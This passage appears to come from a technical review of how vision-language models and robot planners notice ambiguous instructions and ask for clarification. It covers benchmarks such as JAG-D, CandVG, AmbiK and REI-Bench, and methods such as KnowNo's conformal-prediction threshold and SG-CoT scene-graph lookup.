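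Training also improved free-form answers. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model called SceneCOT on example replies, then rewarded it for choosing the right kind of reply while continuing to train it on clear questions. Its pass rate rose from 7.1% to 62.2% when the question named only the type of object, and from 20.4% to 65.8% when an added detail still didn't settle which object was meant. It did not ask for clarification on any of the 1,568 clear questions. Its gains depended partly on the scene, not just the wording. Across all the types of difficult question in the test, including those about absent objects, its accuracy was 75.1% with the scan and 33.2% without it.

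The same training barely helped another model, GPT4Scene, which went from 8.7% to 11.2% on questions that named only the type of object. The SceneCOT results also come from complete scans. The researchers then tested a situation closer to that of a robot that has just entered a room. When they limited the scan to what a virtual camera could see, and adjusted the correct answers to match, overall accuracy fell from 77.2% to 55.2%.

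### Outdoor scenes

Ding and colleagues tried AmbiVer outside ScanNet with 2,079 instructions about seven scenes from Mip-NeRF 360, a collection of places photographed from all sides. Only three of the scenes (a bicycle, a garden and a tree stump) are outdoors, and they account for 853 of the instructions. Across all seven scenes, 64% of the instructions are clear, so a model that always answered "clear" would score 64%. Most of the ambiguous instructions involve spatial terms, and only three involve texture or duplicate objects. A good score on this set is therefore almost no evidence that a system would notice two similar vans in a street.

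Moving vehicles raise another difficulty, because AmbiVer's merging rule assumes that an object stays in one place while the camera moves around it. If a van drives several meters between two frames, its rays may no longer pass close to each other, in which case the system will count one van as two. If two similar vans pass through the same spot at different times, it may count them as one. Ding and colleagues leave changing scenes to future work.

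## Noticing duplicate objects and listing every candidate in human-robot dialogue

When someone speaks to a household robot, it usually has only one camera view and the conversation so far, rather than a full scan of the room. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 give models this kind of input. JAG-D tests whether a model notices that an instruction is ambiguous. CandVG tests whether a model can mark every object the speaker might still mean, which a robot has to do before it can offer a choice such as "the white van or the grey one?"

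### Duplicate objects and vague wording

JAG-D, by Cecchinato and colleagues, has 480 items. Each contains a photograph, a Japanese instruction, the dialogue before it and a box around the object the speaker means. The photographs come from *J-CRe3* (2024), a set of recorded conversations between a "master" and an assistant robot in a living room, a dining room and a kitchen. An actor wearing a head-mounted camera played the robot (*J-ORA*, 2025).

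GPT-5.1 wrote the instructions and dialogues from captions of the photographs, and two native Japanese annotators checked and corrected every item. Of the instructions, 248 are clear and 232 are ambiguous. The ambiguous ones fall into four types:

- **Same object (58 items):** "pass me the mug" when more than one mug is in view.
- **Same attribute (55 items):** "pass me the white object" when several white objects are in view.
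- **Pronoun (61 items):** "put it on the table", where nothing in the sentence identifies "it".
- **Omitted object (58 items):** simply "pass". Japanese speakers often leave out a word that the listener can work out from the conversation.

For the detection test, Cecchinato and colleagues gave the model the photograph, the instruction and a definition of ambiguity, but not the dialogue. The model had to answer "ambiguous" or "non-ambiguous". The first four columns of numbers are detection rates.

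| Model | Same object | Same attribute | Pronoun | Omitted object | Clear instructions judged clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 32.8% | 54.5% | 96.7% | 100% | 94.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 39.7% | 52.7% | 96.7% | 93.1% | 85.9% |
| LLM-jp VILA | 46.6% | 54.5% | 47.5% | 63.8% | 67.3% |
| Sarashina2 | 98.3% | 98.2% | 100% | 100% | 7.7% |
| EvoVLM-JP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The last two models, both built for Japanese, labeled almost every instruction ambiguous, so their high detection rates aren't evidence that they can recognize ambiguity. But Sarashina2 flagged only two of the 480 instructions when the prompt contained no worked examples.

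Qwen3-VL caught every omitted object and 59 of the 61 pronouns, but only 19 of the 58 cases with duplicate objects (33%). The same family of models caught a similar share of duplicates, 27.5%, in Ambi3D, the set of instructions about scanned rooms. Cecchinato and colleagues conclude that current models rely more on surface cues in the language than on the contents of the scene. A model can flag "Put it on the table" from the words alone because they don't say what "it" is, but it has to notice the second mug in the picture to know that "Pass me the mug" is ambiguous.

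An earlier result supports this reading. Chen and colleagues included 626 pictures of a single object with questions such as "What is this?" The wording is vague, but the questions are clear because there is only one object to ask about. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL scored lower on these pictures than on any other part of the test with all five prompts. With two of those prompts, GPT-4o called fewer than half of all questions ambiguous, so a general tendency to answer "ambiguous" doesn't fully explain its errors.

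LLM-jp VILA doesn't fit the pattern, since it missed pronouns about as often as duplicate mugs. But it also flagged a third of the clear instructions, so it may not have been separating clear instructions from ambiguous ones by any consistent rule. Running the same instructions without the photographs would test the explanation more directly. If Qwen3-VL flagged as many pronouns without them, it would be judging by the sentence alone.

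There is also some evidence that models detect more ambiguity than their answers show. The classifier that Riedler and colleagues used to steer models took its input from the activations of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the version Cecchinato and colleagues tested. It distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with 77.2% accuracy on ClearVQA and 93.8% on AQUA, far more often than the model itself asked for clarification. But the classifier might itself be responding to wording, because the ambiguous and clear questions in those datasets differ in more than the number of matching objects.

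### Small groups and different prompts

With 58 items in a group, one item changes the rate by 1.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 22% to 46% for Qwen3-VL's 32.8%, and about 42% to 67% for its 54.5% on shared attributes. These intervals overlap, so it is not certain that shared attributes are easier to notice than duplicate objects. The gap between either rate and the near-perfect rates for pronouns and omitted objects is far too large to be chance.

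The prompt matters more than the size of the groups. Qwen3-VL's figures in the table come from an English prompt with a few worked examples, which gave it its best overall score. Without the examples, its detection rate for duplicate objects fell to 6.9%. With a Japanese prompt and no examples, the detection rate was 56.9%. The Japanese prompt also raised the false alarm rate from the table's 5.6% to 16.9%, but the gap between the two rates grew from 27 points to 40, so Qwen3-VL did better on duplicate objects with this prompt than the table shows.

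A single detection rate for Qwen3-VL on duplicate objects is therefore hard to defend. The difference between types of ambiguity is more stable. Cecchinato and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 in two languages, with and without examples, and in all eight combinations the model detected ambiguity from pronouns and omitted objects more often than ambiguity from duplicates or shared attributes.

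### Picking one object with and without the dialogue

In a second experiment, Cecchinato and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL to draw a box around the object the instruction referred to. The prompt allowed only one box, so the model had no way to flag an ambiguity. Given the instruction alone, it chose the right object for 87.5% of the clear instructions and 55.2% of those with duplicate objects, but for 21.3% of those with pronouns and 24.1% of those that omitted the object. Qwen3-VL was worst at noticing duplicate objects, but its guesses in those cases were right fairly often, perhaps because many of the scenes contain only two mugs. It still chose the wrong object for 26 of the 58 instructions with duplicates.

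Adding the dialogue raised accuracy to 84.5% for omitted objects and 63.9% for pronouns, but only to 62.1% for duplicate objects, a gain of four items. Cecchinato and colleagues see this as further evidence that models struggle with visual ambiguity, but the dialogues may also be part of the reason. For 58 of the 232 ambiguous instructions, the researchers deliberately used a dialogue that doesn't settle which object the speaker means. In one of these, the robot remarks that there are two white mugs on the coffee table, and the user agrees that they look alike and then asks for "the mug", so a model can only guess which one. If many of these 58 dialogues accompany duplicate objects, they would limit the gain for that group.

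Where the dialogue did help, the gain came from its content. Qwen3-VL was right on 69.4% of all ambiguous instructions with the full dialogue and 37.9% with none. With an irrelevant dialogue of similar length, accuracy was also 37.9%. Shuffling the turns of the full dialogue lowered accuracy only to 64.7%, and keeping just the last two turns lowered it to 62.9%.

### Marking every object that still fits

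A model that chooses one object at the end of a conversation may have ignored the other candidates from the start. *Recognizing Dialogue Ambiguity via Candidate Set Visual Grounding* (Inadumi, Lee and Yoshino, 2026) introduced CandVG, which checks the model's candidates after every turn. Its English dialogues come from *InViG* (2023), in which pairs of people talk about everyday photographs until it is clear which object one of them means. A dialogue might begin with "Can you pass me the drink?" After each question and reply, the model has to mark all the objects that the first request could still refer to.

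Annotators worked through 1,249 dialogues this way, adding or removing points on the photograph as the conversation went on. Each turn, with everything said before it, counts as one sample, for a total of 4,833. A single object fits the dialogue so far in 2,549 samples, and two or more fit in the other 2,284.

Inadumi and colleagues use three measures for samples with several candidates. Suppose four drinks fit the request, and the model draws three boxes, two around drinks that fit and one around a vase.

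- **Precision** is the share of the model's boxes that are correct: 2 / 3 = 0.67.
- **Recall** is the share of the true candidates that the model marked: 2 / 4 = 0.50.
- **F1** combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it is 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / 1.17 = 0.57.

A box counts as correct if it passes the usual overlap test, and each true object can match only one box. The final scores are averages over all samples. Recall differs from the detection rate because a model can detect that a request is ambiguous after finding only two of the four drinks, which gives a recall of 0.50. If it then asks "the juice or the water?", a user who wanted the coffee has to correct it.

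F1 is high when precision and recall are both high, but it only mildly penalizes a model that picks one object when exactly two fit. A model that marks only the white van when both vans fit has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. Given the mix of set sizes in CandVG, a model that always marked exactly one correct object would score about 0.47.

### Good at one object, poor at several

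The table shows nine of the 18 models that Inadumi and colleagues tested. The second column covers samples where one object remains, and the next three cover samples with several candidates. The last column gives the share of the one-object samples in which the model marked two or more objects, a kind of false alarm rate.

| Model | Accuracy, one object | Precision | Recall | F1 | Two or more boxes when one object fits |
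|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.780 | 0.819 | 0.599 | 0.649 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.743 | 0.789 | 0.617 | 0.649 | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.762 | 0.772 | 0.480 | 0.543 | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.538 | 0.542 | 74.2% |
| CosmosReason2 8B | 0.519 | 0.647 | 0.455 | 0.478 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.655 | 0.668 | 0.398 | 0.454 | 39.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.819 | 0.838 | 0.326 | 0.441 | 0.6% |
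| InternVL3.5 38B | 0.746 | 0.776 | 0.268 | 0.382 | 0.7% |
| RynnBrain 8B | 0.691 | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.356 | 0% |

Qwen3.5 27B was the best of the 18 models at finding a single object and had the highest precision on sets of candidates. But it marked only about a third of the candidates, and its F1 of 0.441 is lower than the 0.47 a model would get by always marking one correct object. Larger models in the same family were consistently better at finding a single object, but not at listing candidates. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 reached an F1 of 0.494, higher than the 27B model.

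The two versions of GPT-5.6 tied for the best F1, at 0.649. To measure human agreement, Inadumi and colleagues had two pairs of annotators each work on a separate set of 180 dialogues. The F1 agreement was 0.943 within one pair and 0.935 within the other. The annotators could use on-screen boxes from the original dataset showing the objects that the first request might mean, while the models had to find the objects unaided.

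GPT-5.6's lead comes mainly from large sets. Its F1 stayed between 0.63 and 0.67 regardless of how many objects fit the description, while Qwen3.5 27B's fell from 0.565 for two objects to 0.249 for seven or more. With exactly two candidates, as with the two vans, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.646, slightly less than a model would get by always marking one correct object and ignoring the other. The same score could also result from marking both objects in many samples and neither correctly in others. The share of samples in which the model marked more than one object would be more useful for a robot that has to decide whether to ask.

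Qwen3-VL 4B has the opposite problem. Its recall is the highest among the openly available models, but it also marked several objects in 74.2% of the samples where only one fit. A robot that asked for clarification whenever this model drew more than one box would often ask about requests that were already clear.

### Premature commitment

Inadumi and colleagues use the term *premature commitment* for narrowing the candidates to one or a few objects while the conversation still allows more. For example, if a table holds four drinks, two of them in glasses, a model that tracked the conversation correctly would mark all four after the user asks, "Can you pass me the drink?" It would mark two after the user says the drink is in a glass, and one after the user adds that it's the one next to the plate.

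Inadumi and colleagues compared the number of objects marked by three models with the correct number over the first three turns of 1,234 dialogues. Qwen3.5 27B marked too few objects from the first turn. Qwen3-VL 4B started close to the correct number, but didn't drop candidates as the user ruled them out, and marked more objects at the third turn than at the second. GPT-5.6 Luna marked too few in the first two turns and too many in the third, but followed the correct sets more closely overall.

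They also looked at the objects that each new reply ruled out. In the imagined conversation, "it's in a glass" rules out the two drinks not in glasses. A model handles such an object correctly if it marked the object before the reply and dropped it afterwards.

| Model | Marked, then dropped | Marked and kept | Never marked at the earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 46.6% | 8.7% | 44.6% |
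| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.8% | 11.8% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 19.8% | 26.4% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 19.5% | 2.8% | 77.7% |

Qwen3.5 27B rarely kept an object that the user had ruled out, mostly because it had not marked the object as a candidate at the earlier turn. GPT-5.6 also missed more than 40% of these objects at that turn.

Qwen3.5 27B often corrected an early wrong choice as the dialogue went on. Its box was correct in 34.0% of dialogues given only the opening request and in 83.5% given the whole conversation. However, the test let the model change its answer at every turn without penalty. A robot that set off after the opening request would have gone to the wrong object about two thirds of the time. The other person in these dialogues also kept asking questions regardless of what the model marked, whereas a robot that had already settled on one object would have had no reason to ask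 the question that led to the correction.

Most of the dialogues narrow steadily to one object. New candidates appeared in only about 1% of the transitions between turns, so CandVG provides little evidence of how models handle a user who changes their mind and reconsiders an object they had ruled out.

### Missing the objects or leaving them out

A model may list too few candidates because it failed to find the other objects, or because it found them and left them out. To separate the two, Inadumi and colleagues repeated the test with the correct bounding boxes written into the prompt and told the models to select from them. Recall for InternVL3.5 38B rose from 0.268 to 0.696, which suggests that much of its difficulty was in finding the objects. Recall for Qwen3.5 27B rose only from 0.326 to 0.491, so it still left out about half of the candidates even though the prompt contained their coordinates.

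The wording of the request seems to matter here too. Inadumi and colleagues also ran the models on gRefCOCO, where Ding and colleagues had annotators word each phrase so that it clearly covers a whole group. Marking a group is not easy, and when *GREC* (2023) introduced the task, earlier grounding models scored well below the roughly 85% they reached on single objects in RefCOCO. Even so, all 14 general-purpose models had a higher F1 on gRefCOCO than on CandVG. Recall for InternVL3.5 4B was 0.631 on gRefCOCO and 0.258 on CandVG. The comparison is rough because the pictures are different, but it suggests that models can often mark several objects when the phrase is about several. The singular "the drink" may lead them to look for just one. That would be the same reliance on wording that Cecchinato and colleagues inferred from JAG-D.

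### Models trained for robots

Four of the 18 models are versions of Qwen3-VL trained further for *embodied reasoning*, meaning reasoning about space, movement and physical tasks from a robot's viewpoint. *RynnBrain* (2026) describes one of the two families, which was trained in understanding first-person video, locating things in space and time, physical reasoning and planning. The other family is NVIDIA's CosmosReason2.

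This training had no consistent effect. Both 2-billion-parameter models did better than the original Qwen3-VL of that size at finding a single object and at listing candidates. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, RynnBrain was better than the original at finding a single object (0.691 against 0.655) but worse at listing candidates (0.356 against 0.454). CosmosReason2 was much worse than the original at finding a single object (0.519) and slightly better at listing candidates (0.478).

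RynnBrain 8B never marked more than one object when only one fit, and its scores on candidate sets are about what a model would get by always drawing one box. It did no better on gRefCOCO, where the phrases explicitly describe groups and its recall was 0.181. The limitation therefore probably comes more from how the model learned to output boxes than from any judgment that a request was clear. Whatever the cause, a robot built on it would get no sign of a second candidate. CosmosReason2 8B gained on candidate sets but also marked extra objects in 59.0% of the samples where only one fit.

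### Prompts that tell models to keep every candidate

The basic CandVG prompt already told the models to "include all plausible referents, up to a maximum of 15", so their low recall is not due to an assumption that the user wanted one box. Inadumi and colleagues tried adding two more explicit instructions. The first told the model to identify the type of object, list every plausible one in the picture, and then remove those that the dialogue contradicted. The second told the model to keep every plausible object unless the wording or the dialogue clearly ruled it out.

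The procedure raised recall by 0.097 for Qwen3-VL 32B, 0.087 for Qwen3.5 27B and 0.036 for InternVL3.5 38B, and slightly improved precision. The second instruction raised recall less, by 0.042, 0.057 and 0.011 respectively. Even with the procedure, Qwen3.5 27B marked only about 41% of the candidates. Among the 4-billion-parameter models, recall rose only for Qwen3-VL with the procedure and fell in every other case. Inadumi and colleagues point out that small models are the most likely to run on a robot because they respond faster and need less computing power.

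These gains are for samples in which several objects fit, so they don't show whether the longer prompts also made the models mark extra objects once only one remained. Riedler and colleagues found this problem when they pushed models to list or ask more often. A model may also fail to list the candidates even when the system correctly identifies that it should. In Riedler and colleagues' tests on AQUA, in between 58% and 83% of the remaining errors, the model gave the wrong kind of answer even though the classifier had correctly classified the question as ambiguous or not and the system had steered the model in the right direction.

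Newer models can produce long and accurate lists when the task is only to report everything in a picture. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, gave models 50 artificial scenes crowded with simple shapes. GPT-6.1 listed every shape correctly in 20 scenes and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 39, but the totals in the same replies were almost always wrong. In one scene, GPT-6.1 correctly listed all 173 shapes, but its counts added up to 188. A robot's software should therefore count the entries in the list instead of relying on the model's total.

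Listing every shape is easier than CandVG's task in one respect, because no conversation affects which shapes belong on the list. The accuracy also didn't carry over to aerial images and documents, where the lists themselves missed objects. Shi and colleagues found that some errors recurred when they repeated the same request, so if a model leaves the grey van off its list, asking it again may not help.

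## Language-model planners that ask when several actions remain possible

In many robots, a language model called a *planner* turns an instruction into a sequence of named actions such as "pick up the Coke". An object detector or the experimenter lists the objects in view in a line such as "there is a Coke, a bottled unsweetened tea, and a Pepsi", and the user's instruction follows. The planner chooses the next action from this text, without an image of the scene, and other software carries it out.

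If the object list contains "white van by the wall" and "grey van by the wall", the planner has enough information to detect that "the vehicle by the wall" fits both. But if the detector missed the grey van, the planner can't recover it. Tests that supply a correct list therefore measure only whether the planner identifies ambiguity among the listed objects.

### Options, scores and a threshold

The best-known method for making a planner ask is KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help*. It works as follows:

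1. The planner receives the list of objects, the instruction and a few worked examples, and writes four different actions the robot could take next.
2. The system adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order.
3. The planner has to answer with a single letter. The system records the probability that the planner gives to each letter and uses these probabilities as the options' scores.
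4. The system keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold, which it has calculated from past examples.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it shows them to the user and asks which is right.

The single letter in step 3 matters because the probability of a whole sentence depends on its length. When Ren and colleagues scored full sentences instead, the robot asked for help on every instruction with a vague number ("a few blocks"), compared with 79% when they scored letters.

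Hatori and colleagues' picking robot also asked for clarification when other objects scored close to the best one, but its designers had to choose the margin. KnowNo calculates its threshold with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past examples to determine how many options to keep.

### A worked example

Suppose an engineer has nine past instructions and knows which action the user wanted each time. The planner gave those nine correct actions the scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. The engineer wants the correct action to be among the options kept at least 80% of the time, so the permitted error rate ε is 0.2. With *N* examples, the threshold is the *k*-th highest of these scores, where

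*k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. Here *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth-highest score is 0.30.

The user says "drive to the vehicle by the wall". The planner gives 0.49 to "drive to the white van" and 0.46 to "drive to the grey van", and the other three options share the remaining 0.05. Both vans' scores exceed the 0.30 threshold, so the robot asks. If the scores had been 0.75 and 0.22, only the white van's would have exceeded it, and the robot would have driven there without asking.

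The method works because the new instruction comes from the same source as the nine old ones. In a ranking of all ten by the score of the correct action, the new instruction is equally likely to take any place. Its correct action scores below the threshold only if the instruction ranks ninth or tenth, which happens two times in ten. This holds even if the planner's scores are badly wrong as probabilities, although bad scores usually lead to more questions.

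### What the guarantee covers

The method guarantees that the options it keeps will include the correct one at the chosen rate, on average, for instructions like those in the calibration data. This average is also taken over different possible sets of calibration examples. Ren and colleagues wanted a guarantee for the particular set they had collected, so they used 400 examples and a stricter formula. Under that formula, they had to calibrate for about 89% to be 99% sure of a rate of at least 85%.

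To turn this into a guarantee about completed tasks, Ren and colleagues assume that the user always answers correctly when asked, that the robot can carry out the chosen action, and that the text fully describes the objects in the scene. They call the last two assumptions the method's main limitation.

Even when all of this holds, a robot can meet an 85% guarantee without detecting any ambiguous instructions. Suppose 80% of its instructions are clear, and the planner always gives the correct action a score of 0.95. The other 20% involve two vans. The planner always gives 0.75 to the nearer van and 0.22 to the farther one, and users mean each equally often. The threshold for an 85% guarantee is then 0.75, so the robot always keeps exactly one option and never asks. It is right on 90% of all instructions, but it goes to the wrong van half the time when there are two.

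If the same robot moves to a car park where every instruction fits two vans, its success rate falls from 90% to 50%. It still asks no questions, because its threshold is based on the old mix of instructions.

An engineer who knows how large the change could be can allow for it. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) restates a result based on total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. If that distance is at most 0.1, calibrating for 90% guarantees 80% under the new conditions. In the car park, the share of ambiguous instructions rose from 20% to 100%, so the distance is 0.8, and no calibration level can make up for that.

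Changes of this kind also have large effects in practice. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models answered questions after receiving other models' answers. Calibration without those answers gave 90% coverage (the set contained the correct answer 90% of the time). Coverage fell to 74% when the other models all gave the same wrong answer. On low-confidence questions, coverage fell from 87% to 47%, while the overall average that an operator would monitor was still 76%.

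### How often KnowNo asked

In a simulation with blocks and bowls, KnowNo was set to a target success rate of 85%. It asked for help on 18% of instructions that used unusual names for objects ("the cyan receptacle"), 69% of those with a vague direction ("next to the green bowl") and 79% of those with a vague number.

Ren and colleagues also tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. With the same target, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time and asked for help on 67% of instructions. A robot that never asked was right 62% of the time. A simpler rule, which added options in order of score until their total passed a fixed level, had to ask on 81% of instructions to match KnowNo's 87% success rate. With GPT-3.5 as the planner, KnowNo still met its target but asked on 86% of instructions, partly because GPT-3.5 was biased toward the options labeled D and E, whatever those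 options were.

The kitchen instructions included clear ones ("Bring me a Coke"), ambiguous ones, and ones where any of several objects would do ("Bring me a cola"). Ren and colleagues don't report how often the robot asked about each kind, so the 67% doesn't show how often it recognized ambiguity or how often it asked unnecessarily. They also ran a test with two robot arms, in which they say every instruction was ambiguous, usually about which arm to use. KnowNo asked about 92% of these instructions, which is closer to a measure of how often it recognizes ambiguity, and planned correctly on 84%.

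In some of the successful kitchen trials, the robot chose between possible actions without asking. In one, the counter held a Sprite, a Coke and a bag of chips, the kitchen had a top and a middle drawer, and the instruction was "Put the soda in the drawer". KnowNo kept only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot did not ask. This happened to be what the user wanted, so the trial counted as correct. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice of drawer to the language model's bias towards top drawers. The simpler rule kept three options, so the robot would have asked.

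A stricter guarantee requires more questions, because a lower threshold lets more options through. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) tries to reduce the number of questions by training the planner further. When both the correct action and its strongest rival pass the threshold, the model receives a penalty that grows with the rival's score. The paper reports fewer requests for help in a simulated grid world. The penalty makes sense when the rival is wrong, but if both vans fit the description and the user in the training example meant the white one, the penalty also lowers the grey van's score. Training grounding models on a single right answer has the same effect.

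### AmbiK: asking at the right time

KnowNo's tests used short instructions and three or four objects. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks. Each pair has a clear and an ambiguous version of the same task, with the same list of objects. One clear task is to make coffee and pour it into a ceramic mug. The ambiguous version replaces "a ceramic mug" with "a mug", and the list contains both a ceramic mug and a glass one. The lists average 22.8 objects, and the full plans average more than seven actions.

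Language models wrote the tasks, and three people checked them. The ambiguous tasks are of three kinds:

- **Preferences (42%):** only the user knows the answer, as with the two mugs, so the robot should ask.
- **Common sense (42.5%):** the instruction leaves out something most people would know, such as using the toaster to toast bread, so the robot should not ask.
- **Safety (15.5%):** the robot should work out the safe choice for itself, such as a microwave-safe plate.

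Ivanova and colleagues compared five methods. *No Help* always acts on the planner's first choice, and *Binary* has the planner name one action and label it "certain" or "uncertain". KnowNo, its successor LAP, and LofreeCP all use conformal prediction with a target of 80%. LAP, whose paper is now titled *LBAP* (2024), adds a check on whether each action is feasible. LofreeCP samples the planner's answer many times instead of reading its probabilities.

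They ran these methods with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using 100 tasks for calibration and 800 for testing. The table shows how often the robot asked with each combination of method and model, omitting those with which it never asked.

| Method and model | Preferences (should ask) | Clear (should not) | Common sense (should not) | Safety (should not) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, Llama-2-7B | 56% | 58% | 54% | 56% |
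| KnowNo, Llama-3-8B | 50% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| LAP, Llama-3-8B | 8% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-3.5 | 24% | 34% | 40% | 26% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 18% | 22% | 27% | 19% |
| LofreeCP, Llama-2-7B | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LofreeCP, Llama-3-8B | 77% | 75% | 77% | 81% |

Only LofreeCP with Llama-3-8B asked more often about the two mugs than about the ceramic mug, and only by two percentage points. LofreeCP with GPT-3.5 asked ten points less often about the two mugs, when it should have asked. KnowNo never asked with either GPT model, and LAP asked only with Llama-3-8B.

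Binary and No Help also have help rates of zero, but Binary's may be due to the scoring. The measure counts a request for help only when more than one option remains, and Binary produces only one, whatever label the planner gives it. Ivanova and colleagues also measured whether a method was less certain about the ambiguous task in a pair than about the clear one. Those results are hard to use because they write that only LofreeCP passed 10%, but their table gives KnowNo between 16% and 40% with the four models, including 27% with GPT-3.5, which never asked about anything.

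How often a planner asks for help on one set of kitchen tasks is a poor guide to how often it will ask on another. When Ivanova and colleagues ran KnowNo with GPT-3.5 on the 300 kitchen tasks from the original study, it asked on 85% of them and succeeded on 79%, close to the original results. On AmbiK, the same method and model never asked.

### Why token probabilities are a poor measure of uncertainty

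Ivanova and colleagues conclude that the probabilities a model assigns to its next word or letter are probably a poor measure of its uncertainty. KnowNo's score for option A is the probability that the model will write "A", which can be very different from the probability that the user wants option A. With two mugs and no other clue, a good score would be about 0.5 for each. The GPT models usually gave one option a much higher score than the rest, so only that option passed the threshold. Ivanova and colleagues link this to training on human ratings, which made models overconfident in earlier studies.

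Conformal prediction adjusts the threshold but not the planner's scores. If the planner's scores for the two mugs match its scores for a clear task, no threshold will separate the two tasks. Conformal prediction also can't recover a correct action that the planner left off its list of options. Such omissions were probably common with GPT-3.5, because KnowNo's final sets contained only 28% of the key words expected for the clear tasks and 6% of those for the preference tasks.

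Ivanova and colleagues also cite Binary's better score on key words (69% and 34% with GPT-3.5) as evidence against token probabilities. But that score measures whether the planner named the right action, and is weak evidence of whether it asked when it should have.

Sampling repeated answers did not solve the problem either. LofreeCP, which uses this method, asked about clear tasks nearly as often as about ambiguous ones, or more often. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) offers an explanation based on text questions. A model often answers an ambiguous question according to just one reading, so its token probabilities are high and its repeated answers agree. Scores based on either measure showed less uncertainty for ambiguous questions than for questions the model got wrong. Having the model state its confidence in words worked better for some models.

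The four models in AmbiK are from 2023 and 2024, so its help rates may not hold for newer ones.

### REI-Bench: vague references in a conversation

AmbiK presents each instruction without any earlier conversation. In a real conversation, "the heated one" may be clear because the user has just mentioned a potato. *REI-Bench* (Jiang, Zhou and Yang, 2025) tested whether planners can follow such references, using 2,700 examples of household tasks in a simulator.

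The wording comes in three versions. In the explicit version, the user names the object throughout. In the mixed version, the final instruction uses a vague phrase or pronoun, but the earlier conversation names the object. In the implicit version, only the first mention in the conversation names the object, and the rest are vague. Each version is paired with three kinds of conversation, giving nine levels of difficulty: a normal one, one with a confusing name added (a family member called Mrs. Rose, when the room contains a rose), and one that also leaves out some of the relevant details.

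Vague references lowered the success rate of the tested planners by 7.4 to 36.9 percentage points. The table shows results for two language models with the normal conversation, both using SayCan, a framework that picks each step from a robot's known skills. "Target missed" is the share of all tasks that failed because the planner did not identify the right object.

| Wording | GPT-4o-mini: success | GPT-4o-mini: target missed | Llama 3.1 8B: success | Llama 3.1 8B: target missed |
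|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 45.0% | 7.1% | 46.9% | 22.6% |
| Mixed | 25.9% | 37.0% | 30.1% | 38.8% |
| Implicit | 24.3% | 46.2% | 22.1% | 53.9% |

The conversation alone distracted Llama, which succeeded on 57.7% of tasks when it received only the explicit instruction and on 46.9% when the conversation came before it. The test favors Llama, because Jiang and colleagues kept only tasks that Llama had completed when given the original wording.

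Most of the drop in success occurred because the planner missed the target object. In one case it took "the heated one" to mean a plate, although the model correctly named the potato when Jiang and colleagues asked it directly what the phrase referred to. They therefore had the model use the conversation to rewrite the instruction in plain terms, then plan from the new version. This raised Llama's success rate to 59.0% for explicit, 33.6% for mixed and 29.3% for implicit wording, and added about an eighth of a second to each planning step. Just warning the model that the instruction might be vague had almost no effect on success with mixed or implicit wording.

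Jiang and colleagues describe no action for asking the user, so REI-Bench can't show whether a planner would have asked. It also mostly tests references that the conversation resolves. Rewriting "the heated one" as "the potato" helps when there is one potato, but if there are two, a rewrite that expresses no doubt could hide the ambiguity from the planner.

### SG-CoT: counting the matches before acting

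A planner whose own confidence is unreliable can check the scene instead. *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning* (Rana, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents SG-CoT, which makes the planner look up which objects fit the instruction before it acts. A vision-language model first turns the camera image into a *scene graph*, a list of objects with their attributes (color, type) and the relations between them (inside, left of). The planner then searches the graph with two commands, one that returns every object with a given attribute and one that returns every relation of a given kind.

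The planner treats a description as ambiguous when more than one object fits it. For example, a user says "Pick the block inside the red bowl and place it inside the green bowl". The planner searches for red bowls and finds two. It then looks up what is inside each and finds a yellow block in one and a blue block in the other. Because both blocks fit, it asks which one the user means. The user says the blue one, and the planner checks that there is only one green bowl before it moves anything.

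Rana and colleagues ran 400 trials on a simulated tabletop, 100 for each of four cases: a duplicated target, a missing target, a vague word ("something") in place of the target, and a clear instruction. They compared SG-CoT with three earlier planning methods, and the table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A trial counts as detected if the robot asked for clarification, and as completed if the objects ended up where the user wanted them.

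| Method | Duplicates: detected | Duplicates: completed | Missing object: detected | Vague word: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgPrompt | 26% | 24% | 48% | 79% |
| CLARA | 48% | 47% | 37% | 70% |
| Inner Monologue | 70% | 62% | 81% | 95% |
| SG-CoT | 77% | 51% | 96% | 99% |

SG-CoT had the most trouble with duplicate objects. It detected almost every vague word, which can be identified from the instruction alone, but acted without asking in 23% of the trials with two matching objects. Rana and colleagues point out that when there are two red blocks, a planner can carry out the instruction by picking either one, but it can't if the block is missing.

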